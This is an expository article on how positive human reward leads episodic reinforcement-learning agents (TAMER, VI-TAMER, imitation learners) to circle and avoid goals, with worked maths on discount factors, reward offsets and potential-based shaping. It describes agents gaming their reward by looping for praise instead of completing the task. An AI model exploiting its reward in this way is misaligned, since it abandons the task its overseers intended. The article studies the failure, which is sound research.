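# Myopic Reward Maximisation and Goal Avoidance in Episodic Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

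## How an agent learns from human reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, and an engineer usually writes the rule that produces it. But for some tasks nobody can write such a rule, or the person who wants the task done cannot program. Several research groups have therefore let a person supply the number directly by watching the agent act and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. This kind of feedback is called human reward.

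Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe a trainer who wants a robot to come to her. She rewards every action that fits this aim and withholds reward for the rest. A robot that maximises the total reward it will ever receive may learn to walk in circles and never arrive, because each lap includes some steps towards her and arriving would end the reward. No other behaviour earns the robot more, but this is not what she meant to teach. Whether it happens depends on the trainer's tendency to approve more often than she disapproves, and on two choices by the designer: how much weight the agent gives to later reward, and how reaching the goal affects the total reward.

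Developers of language models now more commonly ask a person to pick the better of two behaviours, such as two answers to the same question. Unlike a key press, which marks a single action as positive or negative, a comparison gives only an order, and a model must then be used to infer scores from it.

### State, action, policy and return

A small task that Knox and Stone used in several studies illustrates the basic terms. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, the trainer teaches a simulated robot on a web page to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the cell the robot is in. An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent, here up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The shortest route from the start to the water takes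 19 actions, and each step lasts about 800 milliseconds, slow enough for a person to follow. The trainer presses the slash key to give a reward of +1 and the "z" key to give −1.

Mathematicians describe such a task as a Markov decision process. Its ingredients are the states, the actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each other state, the reward for each action in each state, a distribution of starting states, and a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The last of these says how quickly reward loses weight with delay. The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards with each one weighted by γ once for every step of delay:

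Q(s, a) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + γ³R(s₃, a₃) + … ]

Here s₀ is the current state s, a₀ is the action a being evaluated, and later actions follow the agent's policy. R is the reward, and E is the average over any randomness in the task. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The value of a state, V(s), is the same sum when the first action also follows the policy.

With γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the agent picks whichever action brings the most immediate reward. Researchers call such an agent fully myopic. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away keeps 90 per cent of its weight, and one ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent. At the start, the reward for the last of the 19 moves to the water has about 15 per cent of its full weight. With γ = 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as an immediate one.

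Suppose the agent must choose between an action that earns 1 now and nothing afterwards, and an action that earns nothing now and 1 on each of the next five steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the first action has the higher return, 1 compared with 0. At γ = 0.9 the second has the higher return, about 3.7, and at γ = 1 its return is 5. The discount factor also determines whether an endless stream of reward has a finite return. A reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the sum grows without limit.

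Discount factors are easy to misread because they apply per step, not per second. Knox and Stone give the example of an earlier project that used γ = 0.99, which seems far-sighted, with steps of 5 milliseconds. At 200 steps per second, a reward one second ahead kept only about 0.134 of its weight. In the maze, with its 800-millisecond steps, a reward one second ahead keeps nearly all of its weight under the same γ.

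### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* calls a task *episodic* if it divides naturally into separate attempts, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. An episode ends when the agent reaches a *terminal state* (some papers say "absorbing state"), which may be a goal or a failure. A *continuing* task does not divide naturally into episodes.

When the agent enters a terminal state, the episode ends, and a new one begins from a starting state that does not depend on how the last one ended. The trainer keeps pressing keys in the new episode, but the agent credits none of that reward to its actions in the old one. In the formula for the return, every term after the terminal state is therefore zero. If the move into the water earns +1, the return of that move is +1, no matter how much reward the trainer gives in the next episode.

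Knox and Stone also built a continuing version of the maze, in which entering the goal cell returns the robot to the start and the sum of rewards continues. The same last move is now worth 1 plus γ times the value of the starting state, so rewards the trainer gives on the second trip count, with a discount, towards the decision that finished the first. They remark that one may equally regard the task as fundamentally episodic and the continuing version as a way of tricking the agent. The two versions have the same maze and water, and differ only in which rewards the agent adds together. For a fully myopic agent they do not differ at all, since it gives no weight to anything after the present step.

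### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will approve

The simplest way to learn from human reward is to choose the action expected to earn the most immediate reward, without summing future rewards. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) takes this approach. It assumes that a trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences when she judges it. For example, a chess teacher who frowns at a move is usually thinking of the piece it will lose three moves later. If her frown already reflects that loss, the pupil doesn't need to calculate it again and can look for the move she would like best.

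An ordinary reinforcement learner may get its only informative reward at the end of a task and must then work out which of hundreds of earlier actions deserve the credit. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer spares the agent this search because she responds soon after the behaviour she is judging. Their agent does not learn from the task's own score, if there is one, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour.

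The trainer's reaction time remains a problem. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could respond to each placement separately. In mountain car, a standard test in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and each action was over before the trainer could press a key. For mountain car, Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over several recent actions. They assume that the trainer is responding to exactly one action, though they concede that this will sometimes be wrong. They treat the delay as random and give each action a share equal to the probability that it was the target.

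The mountain car experiments treated all reaction delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the latest action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for anyone to have reacted to it. The action before it overlaps the delay window by 0.1 seconds and gets a quarter of the credit. The two before that get three eighths each. The shares always add up to one, so dividing the credit among several actions doesn't increase the total weight of the press.

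The agent then fits a *reward model*, a function that predicts the human reward for an action in a state. It does this by supervised learning, using examples of states and actions with labels derived from the key presses. Knox and Stone used a linear model, which describes each situation by a list of numerical features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. When feedback arrives, the program compares it with the prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Because similar situations share features, the model can also make predictions for states that the trainer has never seen the agent visit. The model has to keep adapting, since trainers probably expect more for the same reward as the agent improves.

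An agent also needs a rule for steps on which the trainer gives no feedback. The 2009 algorithm learns nothing from such a step, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training. The maze agents in the later studies do learn from it. Each action starts with a label of 0, and key presses add to or subtract from that label, so an action that draws no response teaches the model to predict a reward of zero. Trainers could also give stronger or weaker feedback, because several presses in quick succession add up, and Knox and Stone had told them that the rate of feedback determined its strength.

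The agent uses the model to predict the trainer's reward for each action available in the current state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike many reinforcement learners, it does not have to explore by trying random actions. If it does something the trainer dislikes, she punishes it, which lowers the prediction for that action, and eventually another action has the highest prediction. However, the agent may never try an action whose merits the trainer does not know about. After training, she can leave, and the agent keeps choosing the actions the model predicts she would have rewarded.

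### Handing the reward model to a planner

Picking the action with the highest predicted immediate reward is equivalent to maximising return with a discount factor of γ = 0. The reward model does not require γ = 0. It maps a state and an action to a number, as the reward function in a Markov decision process does, so a designer can use it as that function and have a planning algorithm maximise return at any discount factor.

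Knox and Stone call their version VI-TAMER, after *value iteration*, a standard planning method. Four processes run side by side. One records key presses and divides them among recent actions, a second updates the reward model, a third plans, and the fourth moves the robot. The planner keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of every state and revises it again and again by the rule

V(s) ← max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

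in which R̂ is the reward model's prediction, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. In words, a state is worth the best available combination of predicted reward now and discounted value of wherever the action leads. Each pass through the states carries information about later reward a little further back along the route. In the maze the planner went through all 30 states every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per step of the robot, so that a change in the trainer's feedback showed in the agent's plans within a few steps at most. To act, the robot evaluates the same bracket for each of its four moves and takes the largest. The method does require knowledge of where each action leads, which Knox and Stone supplied.

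When γ is 0, the second term in the bracket disappears, which leaves TAMER. As γ increases, the agent starts to accept poorly rewarded steps to reach better-rewarded ones later. This is attractive because the trainer might then reward the destination and let the planner find the route.

TAMER uses only how the predicted rewards rank the actions within a state. If the model overstated the reward of every action by the same amount, the agent would behave exactly as before. A planner adds predictions over many steps, so their size and sign also matter, as does the number of steps the agent expects to take.

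### The learning objective and the task objective

We can judge the agent by two standards. The *learning objective* is the return that the designer built the agent to maximise, computed from the reward model with a particular γ and with the task framed as episodic or continuing. The *task objective* is what the trainer wants done. She chooses it, and it need not be the obvious one. In Tetris she might want as many completed lines as possible or, as Knox and Stone suggest, as many blocks as possible stacked on the far right. The agent never has access to this objective, only to its own history of states and actions and the feedback she gave.

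The circling robot scores perfectly on the first standard and fails the second. More computing power would not help, because a better planner would only find the most rewarding circle sooner. This is also why Knox and Stone chose such a small maze. When an agent fails in a large task, it is hard to tell whether it maximised the wrong quantity or maximised the right one badly. With 30 states, VI-TAMER comes close to the best possible return, so they could attribute bad behaviour to the learning objective with some confidence.

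In conventional reinforcement learning, a designer who notices such a failure can rewrite the reward function. This isn't possible when a person gives the reward live, often without knowing how the agent will add it up. The maze trainers did not even know the numerical value of their key presses. The designer still controls the rest of the learning objective, so Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, vary the discount factor and ask which setting gives the best task performance when the agent maximises its return. They acknowledge that trainers follow instructions and adapt to the agent they are training, but argue that the designer should fit the objective to the reward people naturally give rather than count on trainers to adjust.

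## Why human reward leans positive

The reward people naturally give is mostly positive. Knox and Stone use the term *reward positivity* for the degree to which a trainer's positive reward outweighs the negative. Anyone designing an agent that plans ahead needs to know how strong this lean is and whether it lasts.

### Counts from four training tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt and sent Sophie back to the start. Trainers could only guide Sophie by dragging the mouse up for a positive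 message or down for a negative one, which set a reward between −1 and +1. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates return by trial and error, with a discount factor of 0.75, so a reward five steps away counted about a quarter as much as an immediate one.

All but one of the trainers succeeded, and on average 69.8 per cent of a trainer's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that people were simply responding to Sophie's improvement, so they examined the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Most trainers were already giving mostly positive rewards. *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) appears to describe the same 18 people, and it is Knox and Stone's source for the figure researchers usually cite, that 16 of the 18 gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter.

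Knox and Stone then reanalysed logs from their earlier experiments, in which 27 people had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 had trained them on mountain car. They compared each trainer's total positive and total negative reward over the whole session. The positive total was larger for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the other, a mountain car trainer, gave equal amounts. Good performance cannot account for this. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines a game, and in many cases averaged less than one, yet all eight gave more positive reward than negative.

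The positive lean was weaker in the maze, where two thirds of the 42 trainers gave mostly positive reward. Most of the rest were training agents with higher discount factors than earlier projects had used.

These are small simulated tasks, and how trainers entered feedback may have affected the balance between positive and negative reward. With the two keys used in mountain car and the maze, trainers could make negative feedback outweigh positive feedback only by pressing a key repeatedly. Sophie's trainers could set the size of each reward and still gave positive rewards more often than negative ones, though these counts do not show how large the rewards were. The maze trainers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Knox and Stone concede that other key values, instructions or algorithms might give qualitatively different results.

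A count of key presses also leaves out silence, which Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) point out some trainers use as a signal. A trainer who approves good moves and stays silent after bad ones produces an entirely positive record, even though her silence means disapproval. The maze agents treated silence as a reward of zero, which is milder than the disapproval she intended.

### Encouragement, guidance and praise for progress

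Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for why human reward leans positive. The first is that people may treat the agent as a social being that needs encouragement and feel bad about punishing it. Several trainers said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. The second is that punishment seemed not to work. A Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to positive or negative reward, but when the reward is negative, the trainer may feel ignored and stop giving it. Thomaz and colleagues planned to test this by having the agent undo its last action after negative feedback, for example by putting down whatever it had just picked up.

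Some of the approval was not a judgement of past behaviour. Sophie's trainers could click on an object to attach a reward to it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it that could have earned a reward. Thomaz and colleagues conclude that the trainers were showing her what to use next, even though their instructions described the rewards as feedback. The learning algorithm could not distinguish these rewards from feedback, so it treated them like any other.

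A trainer may also have a route in mind and approve every move that she would have made herself. An agent that follows the route well then gets approval at almost every step, even if she praises good moves no more readily than she criticises bad ones. This explains a positive balance late in training better than one in the first quarter, when the agent makes many mistakes. To explain the early positive balance, one has to assume that people also praise partial progress, or anything not plainly wrong.

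### Reward as an incentive or as a signal

When a trainer rewards a correct move, she may be offering an incentive, something the learner will work to get more of. Or she may be signalling that the move was right, as a teacher ticks a correct line of arithmetic. If the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever once, nobody can tell the two apart. In a task with several steps they call for different feedback, because a trainer who offers incentives has to make sure that no detour earns the learner more reward than finishing.

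Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task around this difference. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path leads up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are a garden. The teacher wants the dog to reach the house without entering the garden.

Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one. The dog earns 3 by going up twice and right once along the path. It then loses 2 by stepping down into the garden and down again, and earns 1 by stepping left out of the garden to where it began, because leaving the garden is right. Each lap earns a net reward of 2, and the dog can repeat it. Such a loop is a *positive circuit*, a repeatable sequence of actions that returns to its starting state and earns net positive reward.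 A teacher who thinks of her rewards as incentives should avoid creating one, either by rewarding only the arrival or by punishing the detour enough to cancel the gains.

In the first experiment, 39 online workers acted as teachers and judged all 24 possible moves on the grid. Each move came from a different dog, so that teachers would judge it on its own. They answered on a sliding scale from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats, which Ho and colleagues coded from −1 to +1. The total reward for the six moves of the lap averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 teachers.

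Ho and colleagues asked the teachers what a dog would choose, to check whether they thought a dog was too short-sighted to plan such a lap. Of the 39 teachers, 35 said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) analyses these data further and adds several new experiments. The feedback averaged close to zero over all 24 moves, but for 38 of the 39 teachers, a learner that maximised return at γ = 0.99 would have ended up in a positive circuit. A teacher can therefore create a positive circuit even if her feedback is not positive on average, as long as she approves enough moves that the learner can repeat. The average over all possible moves also differs from the average over a training session, because a learner makes the approved moves more often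 as it improves.

Ho and colleagues found two common styles of feedback. Fifteen teachers rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 judged the dog's tile rather than its direction, so they approved of a dog on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Eleven of these 16 had mentioned the house when asked beforehand to describe what the dog had to do, so most of them had understood the task. Their feedback creates a simpler circuit, since the dog can earn reward by pacing up and down the path.

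Praise and scolding are forms of speech, so including them on the scale might have encouraged teachers to communicate. Ho and colleagues tested this with 80 new participants. Half could choose only physical consequences (shock, tap, rub or biscuit) and half only words of varying strength. In the first group, 36 of 40 created at least one positive circuit, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

People do withdraw their rewards once a learner knows the task, but slowly. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which it improved whatever the teacher did, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-move lap on day eight. The lap still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. Another 41 people watched seven perfect days before the lap, and their average reward for it was 0.19, statistically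 indistinguishable from zero. Their reward for correct steps along the path had also fallen, but it still averaged about 0.43, not far short of ordinary praise.

A positive circuit does not by itself prove that the teacher was signalling. Ho and colleagues note that such circuits are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, so a teacher could intend the rewards as an incentive and miscalculate them. Research on punishment gives their signalling interpretation some independent support. Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but causes the offender no loss to work as well as one that causes a loss.

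### How trainers respond to the agent

Trainers also change their feedback as they get to know the agent. Thomaz and colleagues found that rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, though they had expected feedback to decline. In interviews, trainers said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not react immediately. Many also stopped attaching rewards to particular objects after noticing, correctly, that this did not affect her learning.

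The balance between approval and disapproval can also shift. In the maze, one trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 wrote afterwards that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Knox and Stone conjecture that agents with high discount factors push their trainers towards punishment. These agents may also have behaved worse and so given their trainers more to punish. The two explanations are hard to separate because a trainer sees only what the agent does.

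Ho and colleagues tested adaptation more directly by replacing the scripted dog with real learning algorithms. Some treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted, and others treated it as reward to maximise. They ran three versions of the experiment, each with 180 people and ten game days of up to ten moves. In the first, the dog made a random move a fifth of the time, and in the second it always followed what it had learned. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom along the wooden floor without dirtying a white carpet.

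In all three versions, people taught the whole task much more successfully to the learners that treated feedback as a signal. The reward-maximising learners learned to stay on the path, but they often collected praise there without going on to the goal. Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers that punished detours and backward steps and gave a high reward only for reaching the goal by the path. These could teach every type of learner within the same limits, so lack of time does not explain the reward-maximising learners' failures.

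The human teachers either did not notice that learners were exploiting their rewards or did not know what to do about it. Ho and colleagues found no evidence that teachers reduced their reward for correct steps along the path more when the learner was exploiting that reward than when it was not. In the first version, teachers even gave slightly more reward to learners that planned ahead, which were better at exploiting it than those that learned by trial and error.

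This result can be reconciled with the maze trainer's switch to punishment, because the two studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues tracked the reward for the correct steps before the last one, whereas Knox and Stone compared a trainer's total positive reward with the total negative reward. A trainer can punish detours more often while still praising every correct step. The agent then still gains net reward by going around the circuit, unless the punishment for the way back outweighs the praise for the way forward.

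## How positive reward makes an agent avoid the goal

An agent that keeps collecting praise along a path and never goes on to the goal may be doing what its designer built it to do. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits problem*. It arises when reaching the goal would end the episode and the task contains a positive circuit, which is a loop of behaviour that the agent can repeat for a net positive reward.

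Most tasks contain sequences that an agent can repeat. A mobile robot can usually move in a circle. In the maze, it can also push against a wall and stay in the same cell, which is a circuit of one step. The trainer need not have praised every step of the circuit, since the reward model also predicts reward for moves she has never judged.

### When circling earns more than arriving

With γ = 1, a circuit with any net positive reward has an infinite return because the agent can repeat it forever, whereas moving into the goal has a finite return because no reward follows it. Even a goal with a reward of a million points has a lower return than a circuit that earns a hundredth of a point per lap, so the policy with the highest return never reaches the goal.

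When γ is below 1, a circuit that pays c on every step has a finite return of c/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent stands one step from a goal that pays 10 and ends the episode. It could instead set off round a circuit that pays 0.5 per step and leads back to the same spot. At γ = 0.9 the circuit is worth 5, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.99 the circuit is worth 50, so the agent stays away. The two options are equal at γ = 0.95. If G is the reward for reaching the goal, the agent earns more by circling when c/(1 − γ) is greater than G, which is the same as

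γ > 1 − c/G

The value of γ above which the agent avoids the goal depends only on the ratio of c, the reward per step on the circuit, to G, the reward for reaching the goal, so doubling every reward would not change it. Suppose a maze trainer pressed the reward key once, for +1, when the robot reached the goal, and a circuit beside the goal gave 0.5 per step. The robot would stay away from the goal at any γ above 0.5. If the trainer raised only the reward for arriving, it would have to exceed 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999 to make the robot prefer the goal.

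The agent could take a lap or two and then finish. The table compares the returns for a circuit of four steps.

| Discount factor γ | Go to the goal now | One lap, then the goal | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.28 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 11.58 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | infinite |

A single lap starts to pay at the same discount factor as circling forever. For a circuit of k steps, the gain from one lap followed by the goal, compared with going to the goal at once, is

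c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏG − G = (1 − γᵏ) × [c/(1 − γ) − G]

The factor (1 − γᵏ) is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the sign of the gain depends on the bracket, which is the return from circling forever minus the reward for finishing. After the lap, the agent is one step from the goal again and faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it will turn away every time unless its reward model changes.

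Distance from the goal also matters if the steps toward it bring less reward than the circuit. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and the trainer rewards only the arrival. At γ = 0.9, the route has a return of about 3.9, so the agent stays on its circuit for a return of 5, although it would enter the goal from one step away. If the trainer also gives 0.5 for each of the nine earlier steps, the route's return rises to about 6.9 and the agent heads for the goal. Rewarding steps along the way can therefore draw a distant agent to the goal, but it may also create new circuits.

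### When rewards vary round the circuit

In real circuits, the reward is rarely the same at every step. An agent next to the goal usually has to make a wrong move before it can be praised for a right one, and discounting gives more weight to earlier rewards.

Researchers have analysed such cases in *adversarial imitation learning*, where a program gives the reward instead of a person. The agent tries to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. The program, called the discriminator, estimates how likely it is that each move came from the expert, and the agent earns reward for moves that pass as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that one common formula for this reward can never be negative. With this formula, an agent can earn more by moving in loops, or by making tiny movements near the expert's route, than by finishing.

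Their example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent can instead step back from the second state to the first for almost no reward, then earn the reward for the expert's first move again. At γ = 0.99, this detour gives a higher return than going straight to the goal unless the reward for the first move is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last. By their calculation, a fully trained discriminator would reward the first move more than 60 per cent as much as the last.

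Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyse a reward that closely resembles feedback from a trainer who praises right moves and stays silent after wrong ones. The agent earns R for any move the expert would have made and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, it can finish and earn R, or it can alternate between wrong and right moves and earn 0, R, 0, R, .... Alternating has a return of γR/(1 − γ²), which exceeds R once the discount factor γ passes about 0.618. This threshold is higher than the 0.5 that would apply if the agent earned the average reward of R/2 at every step, because the unrewarded move comes first.

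If the penalty for a wrong move equals the reward for a right one, alternating between the two never gives a higher return than finishing, and Jena and colleagues recommend a reward with both signs for this reason. But they assume that the agent has to make one wrong move for every right one. In the experiments of Ho and colleagues, the virtual dog could walk a lap from the tile next to the house with two wrong moves followed by four right ones. With rewards of +1 and −1, and 1 for entering the house, repeating that lap gives a higher return than entering the house when γ exceeds about 0.87. Equal punishment therefore gives less protection where a short detour lets the agent repeat a long stretch of approved moves.

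### Adding a constant to every reward

Subtracting 1 from every reward in the worked example makes the reward 9 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each step of the circuit, so the agent reaches the goal at every discount factor. A fully myopic agent, which only compares the rewards of single actions, behaves as before.

The amount subtracted or added is a *constant offset*. If b is the offset, an episode of T steps gains

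b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or simply bT when γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, an offset of 1 adds 1 to the return of an episode that ends on the next step and 100 to the return of one that never ends. A positive offset thus favours long episodes and a negative offset favours short ones. In a continuing task every policy gains the same amount, so its ranking against the others does not change.

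*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or feedback, includes two that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early by moving to a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Adding 2 to every reward turns the second task into the first, and the best policy changes from leaving at once to staying as long as possible.

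The offset has this effect because the end of the episode has a fixed value of zero, as if the agent stayed in the terminal state forever and received a reward of 0 at every step. The agent therefore does better by continuing if the remaining rewards would average more than zero, and by ending the episode if they would average less.

A trainer who is generous with praise has much the same effect as a designer who adds a positive offset to the reward. She may have no particular zero point in mind. She can press +1 to mean "good", "fine so far" or "better than last time", without intending to give the agent a reason to prolong the episode. Reward models learned from comparisons have a related difficulty, because comparisons don't determine the zero point.

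### When every reward is negative

One apparent remedy is to make all reward negative, so that the agent cannot gain reward by repeating a circuit. If every step gives a reward of −1, the agent maximises its total reward by ending the episode as soon as it can. This produces the right behaviour in a maze where the only way to end the episode is to reach the water.

Negative reward at every step can make an agent prefer failure if failure also ends the episode. Suppose the goal is five steps away, a failure state is one step away, and every step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 1, reaching the goal has a return of −5 and failing has a return of −1. At γ = 0.9, the goal's return is still lower, at about −4.1. Heavier discounting narrows the gap but closes it only at γ = 0, where a step towards the goal and a step into failure both have a return of −1. Sophie, the simulated cake-baking robot,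 would have faced the same choice, because putting the eggs in the oven ended an attempt much sooner than finishing a cake did.

A trainer could punish the failing move more heavily. With γ = 1, the penalty would have to exceed 5 in this example, or 19 if the goal were 19 steps away, as the water is from the start of the maze. She would need to know how far the agent still had to go and set the punishment by that distance rather than by the seriousness of the mistake. Knox and Stone reject all-negative reward on more general grounds. It would require the designer to know in advance that every terminal state is a goal, and the trainer could no longer decide which endings she wants.

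Jena and colleagues tested always-positive and always-negative rewards in five small grid tasks, where agents learned to imitate 1,000 recorded runs of a trained expert. Agents with always-positive reward stayed alive without completing the tasks. Agents with always-negative reward did well in the two tasks where only reaching the goal ended the episode, but settled on poor policies in the other three, where the episode could also end without success. In one of these, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was closed. In another, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. The third had lava near the walls.

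Success in the simpler tasks is weak evidence that the agents learned from the expert. The agents still learned to reach the goal when Jena and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which made the reward the same for every move and removed all information about the expert. A constant penalty and a single exit were enough to produce the right behaviour, so a researcher who tested only on such tasks could easily mistake that behaviour for learning from the demonstrations.

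Allowing both positive and negative rewards does not remove the danger of early termination. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained agent from an expert, so even these rewards start out mostly negative. Agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Human trainers seem less likely to cause this at the start of training, since most praise even a beginner more often than they criticise it.

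### The bicycle that rode in circles

Researchers studying *reward shaping* knew about positive circuits well before Knox and Stone linked them to human reward. Shaping adds reward to a task's own reward so that the agent learns faster. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because the parts of each circle that led towards the goal earned reward and the rest were not punished.

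Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with four positions leading to a goal. Each move forward or back gives a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which gives 100. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move except the last. A forward move now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With γ = 1, it can repeat this indefinitely and collect more than the 100 it would get for entering the goal.

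The designer can fix this by subtracting the bonus whenever the agent moves back. A backward move then earns a reward of −4, and moving forward and back earns −2 in total, as it did without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this solution works in general. The designer gives every state a number called its *potential*, Φ(s), which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

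F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1 this is simply the rise in potential. On a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for a loop of any length. Similarly, a walker who returns home has climbed exactly as far as she has descended. Some steps may earn a bonus, but penalties on other steps cancel it.

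The sum round a loop need not be zero when γ is below 1, but the agent still cannot profit from the extra reward. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that over T steps it adds up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the agent carries on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. From any given state, then, the shaping lowers the best achievable return of every action by the same amount and doesn't affect which action is best.

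In an episodic task, every terminal state must also have a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the agent receives a state's potential on entering it and gives it back on the next step, but there is no next step after a terminal state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that an episode ending after n steps would therefore leave a remainder of γⁿΦ(s_n). If a failure state had a potential of 8 and the goal a potential of 0, the agent would receive a bonus for failing.

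### Why praise does not cancel round a loop

Human praise would be potential-based only if, whenever the agent left a good position, the trainer took back exactly the reward she had given for reaching it. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiments did not do this. Their rewards for a full lap by the dog usually had a positive total, whereas potential differences at γ = 1 would have added up to zero.

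To prevent positive circuits at γ = 1, a trainer must ensure that the rewards in every loop the agent could find add up to zero or less, including loops she has never seen it take. Knox and Stone suspect that giving such feedback would be "severely unnatural" for a trainer. Most trainers in their maze task left at least one positive circuit.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of added reward preserves the best policy in every task. Jenner and colleagues showed that this result usually holds even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. Praise that isn't potential-based can therefore change the best policy in some tasks, though not necessarily in any particular one. The classical theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed while the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists shifting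 feedback among the ways current systems depart from that assumption. Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, but praise from a trainer whose standards change need not fit the extended formula either.

Converting raw praise into potential-based form with a formula has also proved difficult. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 for converting any reward function, but that Behboudian and colleagues later showed the conversion can change the best policy. The latter group's method instead reduces the extra reward gradually, so that it no longer influences the agent by the end of training.

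Shaping with potential differences works when the task has its own reward, as the bicycle task did. The maze robot had only the trainer's feedback. If the trainer had given it only potential differences, with zero potential at the water and γ below 1, every policy would have had the same return from the start state, and the robot would have had no reason to look for water.

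## Experiments on discounting in episodic tasks

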